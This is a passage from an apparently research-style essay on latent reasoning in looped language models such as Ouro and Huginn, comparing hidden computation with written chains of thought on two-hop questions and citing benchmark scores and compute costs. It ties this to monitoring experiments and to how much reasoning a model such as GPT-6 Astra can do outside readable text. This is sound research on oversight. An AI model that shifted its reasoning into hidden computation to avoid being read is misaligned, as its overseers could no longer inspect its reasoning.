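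The second hop is harder still. In the graph problems, every link is in the prompt at its own position, so attention can collect many links at once. A model answering from memory would have to use one blended vector to look up 64 mothers in its weights, which the proof doesn't cover. Questions with supporting paragraphs are closer to the graph problems.

Even in the favourable case, a written chain can answer the same question by going through the list, so the hidden search would only save time. The standard benchmarks also provide little evidence on such questions, since their chain questions normally have one bridge entity per hop. HotpotQA questions that ask for something meeting several conditions come closest.

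A better test would compare continuous thoughts with a written chain trained to list every candidate, using the same compute for both, on questions with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate bridges. If the latent model's accuracy fell more slowly as candidates were added, its extra capacity would be helping it answer the questions.

### Repeating the layers

Looped models, such as the Ouro models from the monitoring experiments, take another route:

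$$F^{(t)} = \text{output layer} \circ \underbrace{M \circ M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{embedding}$$

Here $M$ is the stack and $t$ the number of loops. Nothing forces the state between loops to correspond to words.

Looped models are attractive for two-hop questions mainly because they reuse their layers, and bandwidth has little to do with it. Suppose an ordinary model identifies Stevie Wonder at layer 20, but the weights that link him to Lula are at layer 10. The model has already passed the layer it needs for the second hop. In a looped model, the name passes through layer 10 again on the next loop.

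*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests this with a synthetic network of 2,000 entities. The training data had 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any combination. The test questions required combining two of those facts. Ordinary models struggle with this, but the paper reports that looped models learn to do it because the loops share their weights.

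*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes a control that counts against extra computation as the explanation for the looped model's success. An eight-layer model with the same compute but without shared layers failed. This is the best evidence that a form of hidden computation itself helps with two-hop questions.

However, the looped model succeeded when its training data had about 6.8 two-hop combinations for each individual fact. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, looped models failed to combine new facts when that ratio was only two or four. Ordinary text rarely states who a given song's singer's mother is, so the ratio is probably far lower for most facts.

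The plain looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) uses its second loop for the second hop but still makes mistakes on combinations unlike those in its training data. The paper tests whether the state between loops works better when it is closer to the embedding of the bridge entity. Its design loops word embeddings together with hidden states, which is meant to improve the hidden step by making it more like a word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that looped models with more layers were better at combining unfamiliar facts.

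All these models are small and learned only synthetic facts. Looped models can answer multi-hop questions that an unlooped model fails to answer without writing out intermediate steps, but the comparisons don't show that looping achieves anything that writing the bridge entity couldn't.

### Larger looped models, and what they cost

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens of ordinary text, code and mathematics. The models run their layers four times, because training with eight loops was unstable. A gate can stop the loops early, so in principle an easy question can use fewer loops than a hard one. The table compares the Ouro models with ordinary Qwen3 models on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU, the exam questions.

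| Model | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, four loops | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Ouro matches or beats much larger models on reasoning but not on exams that test knowledge. This fits the researchers' estimate that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and their report that looping makes a model much better at combining facts.

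The comparison controls for neither compute nor training data. Running Ouro's 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running 5.6 billion once, so it matches the 4-billion-parameter Qwen with less memory but more computation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2025), whose looped models matched much deeper ordinary ones on reasoning tasks, but that result is also about the number of parameters. The reasoning versions of Ouro learned from millions of worked examples and still write out a chain, so their scores don't show what loops can do on their own.

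*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines two-hop questions more directly, studying how Ouro's later loops redirect the search for the second fact. The experiments move a later loop's query, the vector that determines where the model attends, into an earlier loop to test whether this rescues two-hop answers. The paper reports that the query still carries an update the model needs, which suggests that the later loops contribute to the second hop. But the experiments compare loops within one model, so they don't show that Ouro does better than an ordinary model that writes down the bridge entity.

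Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat a block of layers many times. They report that more repetitions improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that on grade-school arithmetic, adding repetitions helped Huginn less than letting it write out its reasoning. It also found little sign of orderly intermediate steps inside the repeated layers.

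Each loop is a full pass through the repeated layers, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, so the delay grows with the number of loops. In standard implementations, the memory that holds earlier results grows too. On a two-hop question, this can cancel the saving from writing fewer tokens. Suppose the note "Stevie Wonder." takes three tokens and the answer "Lula" takes two. An ordinary model that writes both runs its layers five times. A model of the same depth that writes only "Lula" runs them eight times if it loops four times per token, or four times if it loops twice. A short written note therefore takes about as much computation as looping, and a person can read it.

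### Large deployed models

Ouro and Huginn are open research models, so outsiders can count their loops and switch some of them off. For GPT-6 Astra, the main public evidence is indirect and consists of the unconfirmed press reports of a looped design and the estimate of how much work Astra can do without a written chain. That estimate suggests that its hidden computation goes well beyond two hops.

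That estimate doesn't show where the ability comes from. More parameters, better data or further training could each improve the answers a model gives without a written chain of thought. To credit the loops, researchers would need to compare Astra with a version trained in the same way and with the same compute, but without repeated layers. To show that written reasoning couldn't achieve the same result, they would also need tasks that Astra fails even when it reasons at length in writing, but solves when given more hidden computation instead.
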